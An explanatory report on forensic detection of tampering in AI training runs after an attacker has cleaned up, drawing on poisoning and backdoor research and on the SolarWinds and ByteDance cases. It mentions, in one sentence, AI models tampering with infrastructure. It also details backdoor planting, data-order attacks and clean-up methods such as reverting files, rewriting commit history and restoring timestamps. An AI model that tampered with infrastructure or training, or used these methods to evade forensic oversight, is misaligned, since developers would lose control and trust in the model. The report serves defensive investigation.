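# Forensic evidence of tampering in AI model training after the attacker has cleaned up

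## Training runs, tampering and clean-up

Forensic work on AI training tries to establish whether someone interfered with the making of a model. A training run produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) on batches of data. Tampering is an unauthorised change to the code, data, settings, randomness or saved state of that run. Clean-up is what the attacker does afterwards to remove signs of the tampering. Investigators then work with whatever evidence the attacker missed or could not reach.

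In a hypothetical case, a company trains a language model for 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, every 1,000 steps. From step 40,301 to step 40,500, someone with access switches the data loader (the program that feeds text to the model) to an altered file. They then put the original file back, restore the configuration line that names it, and rewrite the code repository's commit history to remove any mention of the change. Two months after the run ends, a colleague gets suspicious and asks for an investigation, but the file, the configuration and the commit history all look as they should.

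### One training step, file by file

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step of training as a function:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θ is the weights, and d is the batch of data. The optimizer state, s, is the running averages of past gradients, kept for the update rule alongside the weights. The function f represents the code and settings that turn the old state into the new one.

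At step 40,301, the loader reads the configuration to get the location of the data, the batch size and the seed, which is the number that starts the run's random generators. It often reads the data from a cache, a processed copy that the software prepared earlier, rather than from the original documents. NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale* explains that in Megatron, the company's software for training large models, one process builds three index files at the start. These hold the shuffled order of documents, the place where each sample begins, and the final order of samples. The process writes them to a cache directory, and every other process reads them from there. NVIDIA software also labels such caches with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the dataset's settings and reuses them from run to run. An index built while the altered file was in place can therefore remain after that file is gone.

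The model then makes its predictions on the batch, and the code computes the loss, a measure of how wrong they were. It then uses the loss to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss on this batch. The loss normally goes into a metrics log, perhaps with the overall size of the gradient. The gradient is as large as the model, and the next step usually overwrites it in memory, though some schemes keep a summary. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verifying training runs, records 13 statistics per step plus one for each layer it tracks.

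Next the optimizer combines the gradient with its running averages (Adam, the usual choice, keeps two for every weight) to produce new weights and a new optimizer state. Nothing has to be written to disk until a checkpoint. A good checkpoint holds more than the weights. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-disease classifier, lists the model, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the random-number generators, the position in the data, the step count and a fingerprint of the configuration among the contents of a checkpoint.

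How much of this exists depends on the developer. For *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that outsiders can audit step by step. The seed and the lists of data files fully determine the order of the training data. The saved state of the data stream includes the number of documents consumed from each source and the exact state of the generator that mixes the sources. They also saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the 200 bad steps would have a checkpoint immediately before them, one in the middle and one at the end. The invented company has checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 41,000 but none in between.

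### What an attacker can change

Training data is the obvious target, and the person in the example alters it. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider data poisoning (adding or altering training examples) the main route of attack. They point out that an outsider who plants text on the public web can't control whether the text survives filtering or gets selected. The person in the example doesn't have this problem, because the altered file enters after the filters.

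Changing the order of the data can be enough. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, start from the effect of N plain gradient steps with learning rate η, where Lⱼ is the loss on batch j:

θ(N+1) = θ(1) − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇∇Lⱼ ∇Lₖ + smaller terms

All the derivatives are taken at θ(1). The first sum is the same in any order, but an attacker can change the second by reordering the batches, because it pairs each batch with the ones before it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, reordering whole batches cut test accuracy from about 90% to 78–80%, and reordering individual images cut it to 26–31%. The researchers also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger, by selecting genuine images whose combined gradient imitates that of poisoned ones. The backdoor worked 91% of the time when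 the attacker could see the model's losses and 68% when not, though both figures varied a lot between runs. With altered images, it worked 99% of the time. These were small classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to large language models, but in either case a run can be compromised even when every file in the dataset is intact. An attacker can also change the order by changing the seed, which determines it.

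Code and libraries are the third target. One of the test attacks in *SciCheck* flips the sign of gradients, so the affected weights move the wrong way. The fourth target is settings, such as the learning rate or the share of each batch that comes from each source.

An attacker can also edit the weights or optimizer state directly, or replace the model with a different one. Banerjee and Aarne worry about replacement but give direct edits a lower priority because they consider them easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding noise makes the loss jump relative to logged checkpoints. Their reasoning holds for these crude edits but may not apply to a small, targeted edit that leaves the average loss unchanged.

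Any of these routes can serve either of two aims, which the IAPS report calls sabotage and subversion. Sabotage degrades the model or its performance, while subversion plants a behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a backdoor or a "secret loyalty" that needs no trigger. The best-known insider case looks like sabotage. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired someone who allegedly interfered with its training tasks (Fortune, 2024). *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that the company then sued the former intern for about $1.1 million, alleging that the intern tampered with code in June and July out of frustration over how the company allocated resources. People Matters, a trade site, repeats further allegations from other media, including random delays, reversed training steps and a backdoor in checkpoint files. If true, the backdoor would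 suggest subversion as well as sabotage, but these allegations are second-hand.

Failing jobs and bad scores are hard to miss, so after sabotage the investigator mostly has to find out who did it and how. With subversion, the investigator may not even know whether any tampering took place.

### Clean-up and its limits

Attackers clean up in four ways. Reverting restores an earlier version, as with the file and the configuration line in the example. Deleting removes a record. Overwriting keeps the record's name and replaces its contents. Forging creates a false record, such as the rewritten commit history, which shows a sequence of changes that never took place.

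A missing or overwritten record is weak evidence on its own, because honest runs delete and overwrite things constantly. Even *SciCheck*, which is designed for verification, has the trainer delete each epoch's checkpoints except the few drawn for checking. Malicious deletion doesn't imply a cover-up either. An engineer in Beijing went to prison for deleting 89 terabytes of AI models and training data, and the motive, according to the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), was to free server space for personal use. Forged records can also be very hard to detect. When Nguyen and colleagues built fake runs from genuine per-step statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish them from honest runs.

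But restoring the inputs doesn't undo what they did to the weights. Under the simplest update rule, each step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient g, so the finished model is

θ(final) = θ(start) − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀₀₀)

and 200 of those terms came from the altered file. Putting the original file back changes none of them. The run also computed every later gradient at weights that the bad batches had already moved, so the influence spreads into the clean steps too.

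The exception is a restart. If someone reloads the checkpoint from step 40,000 and trains forward on the proper data, the 200 steps drop out of the sum. This discards any backdoor those steps added, but it still wastes some computing time, which may have been a saboteur's aim. The restart can also leave its own entry in the job records. The checkpoint has to predate the tampering. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for locating hardware faults in training, makes the same point about accidental corruption, which can return if training restarts from the newest checkpoint. A matching checksum proves only that the stored bytes are the ones the run saved, not that the state was right at the time.

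In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how long the effect of tampering lasts, in the closest published test to the example. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its midpoint and mixed in poisoned samples for 100 to 300 steps. The samples taught the model to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger, and in the best cases it did so almost every time. Over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, the backdoor wore off slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. The invented run has 59,500 clean steps left after the tampering, far more than 1,700, so the backdoor might well have faded by the end.

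However, a backdoor planted during pretraining, the long first stage, can survive later clean training without showing up in a capability test. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed such backdoors through three clean later stages. With an ordinary phrase as the trigger and the more effective of two poison designs, a 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour at least once in 32 tries on 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of test cases after the successive stages. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10% to 14%. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, and the clean ones 58.3%.

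An investigator therefore wants other records as well, and which ones might survive depends on what the attacker touched.

| What the attacker changed | What a revert hides | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The file on disk matches the approved version again | Cached token files and indices, storage snapshots, access logs, odd loss values around the affected steps |
| Data order or seeds | The seed and shuffle settings look original; the dataset never changed | Cached shuffle indices, generator state and data position in checkpoints |
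| Code and libraries | The repository and installed packages match the approved versions | Job records, saved software images, colleagues' copies of the repository |
| Settings | The configuration file reads as approved | Settings stored with the run's results, configuration fingerprints in checkpoints, the logged learning rate |
| Weights or optimizer state | The original checkpoint is back in place | Neighbouring checkpoints, copies or hashes held elsewhere, a jump in the logged loss or weight size |

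Some of these records cover less than they appear to. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026) acknowledges the limits of its own run record, which stores the code revision and a hash of the dataset's manifest (the list describing its files). The revision doesn't capture files that someone modified without committing them, and the hash covers the list but not the contents of the files on it. In the 200-step example, both the revision and the hash could look normal.

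### Who might do this, and why concern has grown

The attacker could be an outside intruder, an insider, an AI agent with write access, or some combination. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note, also allows for this range. Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely attackers and that insiders are moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

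They thought that current AI models probably lacked the ability to subvert a successor's training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has since discussed infrastructure tampering as part of a wider pattern of misalignment in its models. Such tampering falls well short of corrupting a successor, but it means that an investigator can't assume a person made every unexplained change.

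Part of the growing concern is how little poisoned data an attack needs. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and for the largest model that was 0.00016% of the training text. Forethought is more worried that a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors once AI systems do most AI research, and argues for starting on defences before that becomes possible.

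Security specialists have also taken up the subject. Geller (2026) reported in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising a single hardware component could let an adversary change model weights. Two weeks later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in a Microsoft post, *Trained to betray*, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.

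Fewer actual cases are known. Besides the ByteDance case, Banerjee and Aarne report that the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving malicious text in public code repositories. Neither account describes an insider who planted a behaviour and then restored everything they had changed. Perhaps nobody has done this, but the public record would look the same if someone had and the clean-up had succeeded.

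## How digital forensics deals with an intruder who has cleaned up

People who break into computers have long deleted logs and restored the files they had altered. Brezinski and Killalea (2002) noted in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227) that attackers were increasingly hiding evidence of what they had done. That short document and a longer 2006 manual from NIST, the US standards agency, set out the basic routine of digital forensics, which is to collect and interpret computer data so that the findings hold up if challenged.

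### Collecting and preserving the evidence

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86) divides an investigation into four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Investigators first identify, label and copy data from every source that might matter. They then extract the relevant parts from what can be an enormous amount of data, use them to answer the question that started the investigation, and report their findings, their methods and any work still to do.

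In the example of the 200 altered training steps, investigators would start with collection, copying the data cache, the checkpoints and whatever logs exist. During examination, they would extract everything dated around steps 40,301 to 40,500. During analysis, they would try to determine whether the loader read the approved file during those steps, and in the report they would have to state how sure anyone can be of the answer.

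Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to collect evidence before analysing it, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Their sample "order of volatility" starts with the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the list of running programs, then temporary files and the disk. Remote logs, the physical layout of the network and archived media come last. They warn against shutting the machine down too early, because the contents of its memory would be lost and the attacker may have rigged the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. They also tell investigators to bring their own tools on read-only media, since the attacker may have tampered with the programs on the machine.

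Two months after a training run ends, the contents of the machines' memory are long gone. Files on disk can be short-lived too, and NIST gives the example of logs that newer events overwrite. The company's first job is probably to stop its own systems from deleting old logs, caches and storage snapshots on schedule. It should be more careful about turning on extra logging, which NIST warns can alter the evidence and alert the attacker.

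Investigators then hash each item as they acquire it. If the copy's hash matches the original's, the copy is faithful, and anyone can repeat the check years later. Investigators analyze a second copy and leave the first untouched. The hash can only reveal changes made after it was taken. If the company hashes its restored data file today, the hash will match the cleaned-up version. Investigators would need a hash or copy from step 40,301 to tell whether the file was different then.

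The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. Brezinski and Killalea say it has to cover who found the item, where and when, who examined it, who stored it and how, and how each handover took place. This record matters a lot when the suspect may be a colleague, because the engineer who would normally copy the checkpoints might be the person who altered the data. NIST prefers an independent third party to do the forensic work if an incident may involve a member of the response team.

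### Why investigators compare independent records

A single action usually leaves traces in several places, so comparing records may expose a careful forgery that would be impossible to spot from one log alone. A remote login, for instance, can appear on the machine itself, on the server that checks passwords and in the firewall's records. To hide it, the attacker has to alter all of these and keep them consistent with each other and with everything left unaltered. If the attacker misses even one record, that may be enough for an investigator to detect the login.

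NIST recommends preparing for an intruder's cleanup by sending copies of logs to secure central servers and making regular backups, which show the system's state on a given date. When investigators can't get the main source, they should look for another source with some of the same data, such as an internet provider's records. The value of these records depends on who could change them, because five logs that one administrator can edit are not much better than one.

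Clean-up can also leave its own signs. One is a gap, such as half an hour without entries in a log that normally gains one every minute. Another is an impossible time, as when a job reads a file hours before the file's recorded creation. Records may also disagree. For example, a scheduler might show that a job completed 1,000 steps while the metrics log holds only 800 loss values. As with missing files, the cause may be innocent, such as a crash in the logging service. Clocks also drift, so Brezinski and Killalea want investigators to record each machine's clock error and whether its timestamps use local or universal time.

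SolarWinds' *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations* (2021) says that the intruders who breached the software company removed evidence of their activities. It lists the group's methods, which include altering or disabling audit logs and timestamps, deleting files and programs after use, and giving files names that imitate legitimate ones. The list draws partly on outside research, so the intruders may not have used all of these methods on SolarWinds' own systems.

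### SUNSPOT, a file swap during the build

The SolarWinds breach is also the closest known precedent for tampering with a training run and then restoring the files. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies use to monitor their networks. Between March and June 2020, it shipped Orion updates containing a backdoor now known as SUNBURST. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them, though SolarWinds estimates in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100. The US government blames Russian intelligence, but Russia denies involvement.

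Software developers write source code, and a build server compiles it into the product that customers run. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that SolarWinds hired, the intruders installed a program, also called SUNSPOT, on the build server. It checked every second whether a compiler was running. When the compiler was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the compiler finished. SolarWinds's source code repository never changed, but the compiled product contained the backdoor and carried the company's valid signature.

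The intruders did a trial run in October 2019 and began the real injections in February 2020. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, they removed their code from the company's systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack only in December. Two customers had reported suspicious activity in the meantime, but neither investigation found the cause.

An outside security firm, FireEye, discovered the attack. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* describes how FireEye noticed a strange second phone registered to an employee, found an intruder in its own network and traced the intrusion to Orion. Its staff then decompiled Orion, turning it back into something close to source code, and found the backdoor.

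SolarWinds' investigators now knew that the product contained malicious code but not how it had got there. In *Working together*, Nides says that his team from KPMG started with the source repository and went back over two years without finding any malicious change. The server that coordinated the builds also looked normal. They found SUNSPOT only when they got to a machine that compiled the code. In TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*, a KPMG investigator recalls that a developer also happened to find a switched-off virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with the compiled malicious code still on it. The intruders' June clean-up had apparently missed this copy. In all, the investigators went through about 100 terabytes of data.

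#### What was left to analyse

CrowdStrike's main evidence was SUNSPOT itself, which was still on disk under a name that imitated a Windows component. A scheduled task had started it whenever the machine booted. SUNSPOT also kept an encrypted log, disguised as a file from the software company VMware, that recorded the time of each attempted swap and any errors, including a failure to restore the original file. The program contained the log's key, so the analysts could work out the format, but the extract they published comes from their own test run. SUNSPOT also used two named locks that exist only in memory while a program is using them, so an investigator could have seen them only on a running machine.

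The program contained a build timestamp of 20 February 2020. SolarWinds gives the same date for the start of the injections, but it may have taken the date from this timestamp, in which case the match is not independent confirmation. The intruders also controlled the machine that produced the timestamp, so they could have falsified it.

ReversingLabs, a security company that worked only from the published Orion files, had better timestamps. In the first backdoored library (a component of Orion), the compile time matched the time in the debugging data, and the file was signed less than a minute later. The signing time came from a remote server that the intruders couldn't tamper with. This left almost no time to swap the finished library and fake its details, so ReversingLabs concluded that the intruders had inserted the backdoor before compilation. That was correct, but the timestamps couldn't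 show whether they had changed the repository or only the build machine. Investigators needed SolarWinds' internal records to determine that.

The intruders had more success in hiding who they were. CrowdStrike compared the injected source code with code decompiled from the backdoored product and found the two very similar, with generic names and no developers' comments. It concluded that the intruders had probably removed personal traces from their code before using it. CrowdStrike named no culprit at the time, but MITRE's *SUNSPOT* (2021), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, now attributes the program to a group known as APT29.

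#### What a comparison of source and product could have shown

Comparing the repository with the product could have revealed the backdoor, which a check of the repository alone would never have found. The decompiled product contained an instruction to start the backdoor that was missing from the source file in the repository, along with a whole block of code that had no counterpart in the source. Since the repository was clean, the change must have happened during the build.

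The comparison might have revealed the tampering even before the backdoor existed. ReversingLabs found that the October 2019 version already contained an empty code class (a container for functions) that would later hold the backdoor. Between that version and a backdoored one, the library also gained abilities that seem odd for a routine update, such as changing account privileges and shutting down the computer. ReversingLabs argues that a check of this kind would have caught the attack much sooner. The differences were in the files, but the claim deserves some scepticism because ReversingLabs was developing tools for such checks and already knew what to look for.

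Another way to check would be to rebuild the product from clean source on a different machine. On the infected server, SUNSPOT would have swapped the file again, and the two products would have matched. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to compromise all three in the same way.

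### Forensics for AI systems

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, made an early proposal to extend digital forensics to failures of AI systems. One branch of their proposed field examines the training objective and settings, the dataset, and the simulated environment if the model learns by trial and error. They point out that a dataset's modification history can help identify both a manipulation and the person responsible. An attacker therefore has an obvious reason to rewrite that history. Baggili and Behzadan expected criminals to use decoys, false evidence and forensic cleaning in AI cases too.

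When deciding whether to admit expert evidence, US courts applying the Daubert guidelines ask whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Comparing hashes should easily meet these criteria. An expert who claims to have found tampering in a model's weights would have more difficulty meeting them, especially the one on error rates.

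*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme with four phases, which are collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. What an investigator can do in each phase depends on their access. White-box access includes the weights, training data and pipeline. Grey-box access covers the records of a deployed system but not the model's internals, and black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other externally visible behaviour.

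They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has logs but no weights, reaches a medium-confidence finding about how the assistant came to act this way. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the behaviour is systematic but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. By then the provider has updated the model, so the regulator can't test the version that did the harm.

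Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose an order of volatility for AI systems. The table lists its nine layers, shortest-lived first, as they apply to the 200-step example two months after the run.

| Layer | How long it lasts | Possible use in the 200-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips | New work overwrites it almost at once | None |
| The full text given to the model for one request | Disappears unless the system logs it | Might contain a backdoor's trigger, if someone has used it |
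| Network and tool traffic in transit | Disappears unless someone is capturing it | Little, unless a capture from the time exists |
| Memory of the host computers | Lasts while the machine and program run | None |
| Logs of the deployed model's requests and answers | Last if logging is on | Might show the model misbehaving |
| Document stores that the model searches | Change as people add and remove documents | Little |
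| Records of AI agents' actions, and the agents' memory | Last where the software keeps them | Important if an agent made the change |
| Checkpoints and weights | Fairly stable | Checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 41,000, and the finished model |
| Training data, pipeline and their history | The most stable layer | Caches, old copies and job records, if they survive |

For tampering with training, most of the useful evidence is in the last two rows. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this durable evidence is often the most telling and the hardest to reach, because it usually stays with the developer. The EU AI Act's logging duties mostly help with the logs of deployed systems, so a customer or regulator who suspects a backdoor depends on the developer's cooperation. If the attacker is an insider, the developer both holds the evidence and employs the suspect, who may still have access to it.

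The order treats evidence as "stable" if it decays slowly in normal use, but an attacker with write access can delete a checkpoint as easily as a log. The order also has no separate place for short-lived training records, such as gradients. Someone investigating a training run would probably need a different order, starting with whatever the company's systems will delete next.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

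### How well the SolarWinds comparison holds

Much of the SolarWinds investigation applies to the 200-step example. The altered data file corresponds to the swapped source file, the training run to the compiler and the finished weights to the product. Investigators can hash files and compare the times of jobs, checkpoints and logins, as in any other case. They should expect the repository to look clean and go on to examine the machines that ran the data loader and the cache it read from. A forgotten copy of the altered file on a switched-off machine would be as valuable as the one at SolarWinds.

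Comparing the inputs with the product is much harder for a trained model than for compiled software. SolarWinds can compile the same source three times and check that the results agree. The compiled files may differ a little, for example in the build times they contain, but an engineer can usually find and explain the differences. Small numerical variations can make a repeated training run produce different weights even when nothing has changed, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this also gives an attacker some plausible deniability. Repeating 100,000 steps of a large run also takes far more computation than recompiling a program.

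An investigator also can't read a weight file the way they can read code. FireEye could decompile Orion and read the malicious code, and ReversingLabs could point to the few lines that started it. The 200 bad steps only change weights that the other steps also adjust. If an investigator compares the checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 41,000, most of the weights will probably have changed, as they would after any 1,000 steps. Some techniques can trace a behaviour to particular training examples or inspect a model's internal activity, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the results as indicators and not as automatic proof of a cause.

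The SolarWinds investigators also knew that an attack had happened, because intruders had used SUNBURST to get into FireEye's network, whereas the company in the example has only a colleague's suspicion.

The two cases also leave different evidence. SUNSPOT had to stay on the server for several months to wait for builds, so investigators could find it there. Someone who swaps a data file by hand for 200 steps doesn't need to install anything, but if they restore only the original file, the run's caches, checkpoints and logged losses remain unchanged.

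## Access logs, job records and other traces of who did what

The machines that carry out a training run keep records, mostly for billing, debugging and security. An attacker who restores a data file may not be able to change these records, or may not know they exist. The records can also help investigators find out whose account made a change and when, which they can't learn from the weights.

### The records around a run

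Most teams keep their code and configuration in Git, a version control system that stores each committed version in order. A commit includes an author and a date, but the author's own computer supplies both, so neither is strong evidence. The server that holds the shared copy can log each push (an upload of commits), recording the account responsible and the time on the server's own clock. Rewriting an old commit changes the identifier of every later one, because each identifier is a hash that depends on the one before. In the 200-step example, a colleague who downloaded the repository after the attacker's change but before the rewrite would still have the missing commit.

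Training jobs usually run in a container, a package of software that includes libraries such as PyTorch. A container starts from a stored image, and the image has a digest, which is a hash of its contents. If the job's records include the digest, investigators know exactly which image it used. A label like "training:latest" is much less useful because it can point to different images over time. The digest doesn't cover changes that someone makes inside the container after it starts. To find those, investigators have to compare the container's library files with a fresh download before the system deletes the container.

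The job scheduler assigns jobs to machines. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, can record who submitted a job, when it started and stopped, which machines it used, and whether it finished, crashed or was cancelled. It can also store the script that launched the job if an administrator has turned that on. These records are good for finding restarts and cancelled jobs, but they don't show changes to a file that a running job reads.

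Storage access logs can show which account read, wrote or deleted a file, and from which machine. Many companies log changes but not reads, because a training run makes an enormous number of reads. Investigators can also check a file's timestamps. Ordinary tools can set the modification time to anything, but Linux also keeps a change time, which updates whenever the file's contents or properties change and which those tools can't set directly. A file with a modification time in January and a change time in March is worth investigating, although restoring a backup or adjusting permissions produces the same pattern.

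Snapshots preserve the files as they were at one moment. The altered file in the example might be in place for only 40 minutes. If the timing is random, hourly snapshots have about a 67% chance of catching it, and nightly snapshots have about a 3% chance.

Sign-in logs show which account logged in, when and from where. They don't show who was using the account, so they are least useful when a whole team shares one. Training jobs also tend to read data through a service account that isn't assigned to any one person. Network flow logs record which machines exchanged data and how much, but not the contents. They could show that a laptop sent several gigabytes to the storage server on the night of the tampering.

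Metric dashboards display the loss, the training speed and whatever else the training code reports. In an investigation, they are mainly useful for linking step numbers to clock times, because storage servers don't record which step a run has reached. But anyone who controls the training code can make it report false values.

Accelerators, the chips that do the calculations, report their power draw and how busy they are. These readings can reveal a pause, a restart or an undeclared job. They would probably reveal nothing about the 200 steps, because the chips do the same amount of work on altered text as on approved text. Meters in the building's power supply are cruder, but machine-learning engineers normally can't change their readings.

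Many of these records expire quickly. The table gives some common defaults, which companies can change.

| Record | Who can usually alter it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Git history | Anyone with permission to overwrite the shared branch | Indefinitely, but servers eventually discard commits that a rewrite has removed |
| Git push log | Server administrators or the hosting company | Seven days on GitHub's enterprise cloud service; varies on a company's own server |
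| Container images | People who can publish to or delete from the image store | Until someone or an automatic rule deletes them |
| Scheduler records | Cluster administrators | Indefinitely in Slurm's database unless an administrator sets a limit; one hour for event messages in Kubernetes, another system for running jobs |
| Storage access logs | Storage administrators | Often weeks or months, if logging is on |
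| Storage snapshots | Storage administrators | Often days or weeks |
| Sign-in logs | Administrators of the login system | 30 days on paid plans of Microsoft's Entra service |
| Network flow logs | Network administrators | Days to months |
| Metrics | Anyone who controls the training code, and often any project member | 15 days in Prometheus, a common monitoring tool; until deletion in many experiment trackers |
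| Power and utilisation | Machine administrators, or building staff for the meters | Often the same as other metrics; sometimes longer for building meters |

In a small team, one person may hold several of these administrator roles, so a single suspect may be able to alter or delete records that look independent in the table.

### A timeline of the 200 steps

Suppose the run in the example starts at noon on 1 March and takes 12 seconds per step. Steps 40,301 to 40,500 then run from 02:20 to 03:00 on 7 March. The data loader rereads its configuration every 100 steps, so the attacker can switch files without restarting the job.

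The investigation begins on 15 May, 69 days after the tampering. Under the default retention periods above, GitHub's push events, Microsoft's sign-in logs and anything stored only in Prometheus have expired. The company still has Slurm's job records, an experiment tracker that timestamps every step, and a storage log that includes reads and goes back 90 days. It also has the repository, with its rewritten history.

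The storage server's clock ran 90 seconds fast, so the investigators corrected the timeline. Without the correction, the switch would seem to happen seven or eight steps late.

| Time on 7 March | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| All night | Repository history | The configuration names the approved file, with no commits between 4 and 9 March |
| All night | Scheduler | The run has the machines to itself and doesn't restart |
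| 01:20 | Metrics log | Step 40,000 ends |
| 02:20 | Metrics log | Step 40,301 begins |
| 02:20 | Storage log | The run's machines stop reading the approved file and open another one |
| 02:20–03:00 | Storage log | They read 3.2 gigabytes from the other file |
| 03:00 | Metrics log | Step 40,500 ends |
| 03:00 | Storage log | The machines go back to the approved file |
| 04:40 | Metrics log | Step 41,000 ends |

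According to the repository, the run should have been reading the approved file all night, but the storage log shows that it read something else for 40 minutes. The scheduler's records make it unlikely that another job was responsible, and the metrics log shows which steps to examine. Each of the four records could look normal when checked alone.

The amount of data read is another check. If each step uses 4 million tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads) and each token takes 4 bytes, then 200 steps need 3.2 gigabytes, which matches the amount the machines read. In practice the match would be rougher, because data loaders read ahead and sometimes keep data in memory.

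A swap would be harder to detect if the attacker gave the altered file the approved file's name. The storage log would then show the expected name throughout, so investigators would need a logged file size, a version number or a snapshot taken at the right time.

The timeline also doesn't identify the attacker, because the run reads both files through its service account. The investigators should look for the entries where someone created and later deleted the other file, then check who was using that account. They should also ask whether anyone authorised a temporary replacement and forgot to record it.

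### The ByteDance intern

In the ByteDance case, login records helped colleagues identify a suspect. Most public information about the evidence comes from those colleagues, and the former intern disputes much of their account.

ByteDance has said little about the evidence. As Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, it said the intern worked on its commercial technology team and that the interference didn't affect its commercial projects, online business or large models. The Chinese news account 申妈的朋友圈 (2026) describes an internal notice from November 2024 in which ByteDance made the same accusation as in its lawsuit and said the target was a research project's training tasks.

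The lawsuit demanded 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode. Mo and Goh, writing for Reuters, attribute their description of the sabotage to a state-owned newspaper that cited an internal ByteDance memo. The notice and the reports of the lawsuit therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Anonymous posts in October 2024 claimed that the attack involved 8,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) and caused losses of up to $10 million. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated". Some posts also claimed that the intern attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing.

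Two fuller accounts appeared in October 2026. In a podcast, the former intern admitted stopping or freezing another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, and denied touching anyone else's experiments. Former colleagues then published a statement alleging that the interference lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of the people named as vouching for the statement and found that all had interned at ByteDance (*被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出*, 2026), which makes the statement more credible but doesn't verify its claims.

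字母榜 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, compared the statement with the podcast and the company's notices. According to the colleagues, a team member found altered PyTorch code inside a container on 30 July 2024. The team checked the machine's login records and found that only its owner and the intern had logged in. The intern said they had wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence, so it put the matter aside for the day. On 31 July, another colleague found a large number of suspicious files in the intern's personal directory, and the team compared them with the faults of the previous months. ByteDance's security team then questioned the intern.

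The login records narrowed the search, but they could only show that an account had been on the machine, not what the person did there. They also wouldn't cover someone who changed the software by another route, such as a shared disk. The files are stronger evidence if they match the altered code and the faults, but outsiders can't check this because the original files and logs aren't public.

The colleagues also allege that an installation script restored the altered files' modification times, owners and permissions. If so, this was an incomplete attempt at clean-up, because the files' change times or a comparison with the official PyTorch package might still have exposed the alterations.

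One fault from March shows how a repair can deprive investigators of evidence. A colleague's experiments kept failing until they downloaded a fresh copy of a model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, but nobody knew why this fixed the problem. Z Finance (2026), which retells the colleagues' account and warns that it is one-sided, says that the team found the explanation months later in old commit records. Comparing the hashes of the old and new copies might have revealed the tampering in March. The retellings disagree about what the intern allegedly altered. 字母榜 describes changes to the model's weights, while Z Finance describes changes to stored text features that the model had produced.

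Scheduler records could help settle the dispute over how much interference there was. Five manual stops within ten days should show up as a handful of jobs that ended abruptly, all belonging to one person, while months of interference would probably leave far more failures, spread across two projects. Investigators would also need the training metrics, because the colleagues describe runs that kept going but had sudden jumps in the loss.

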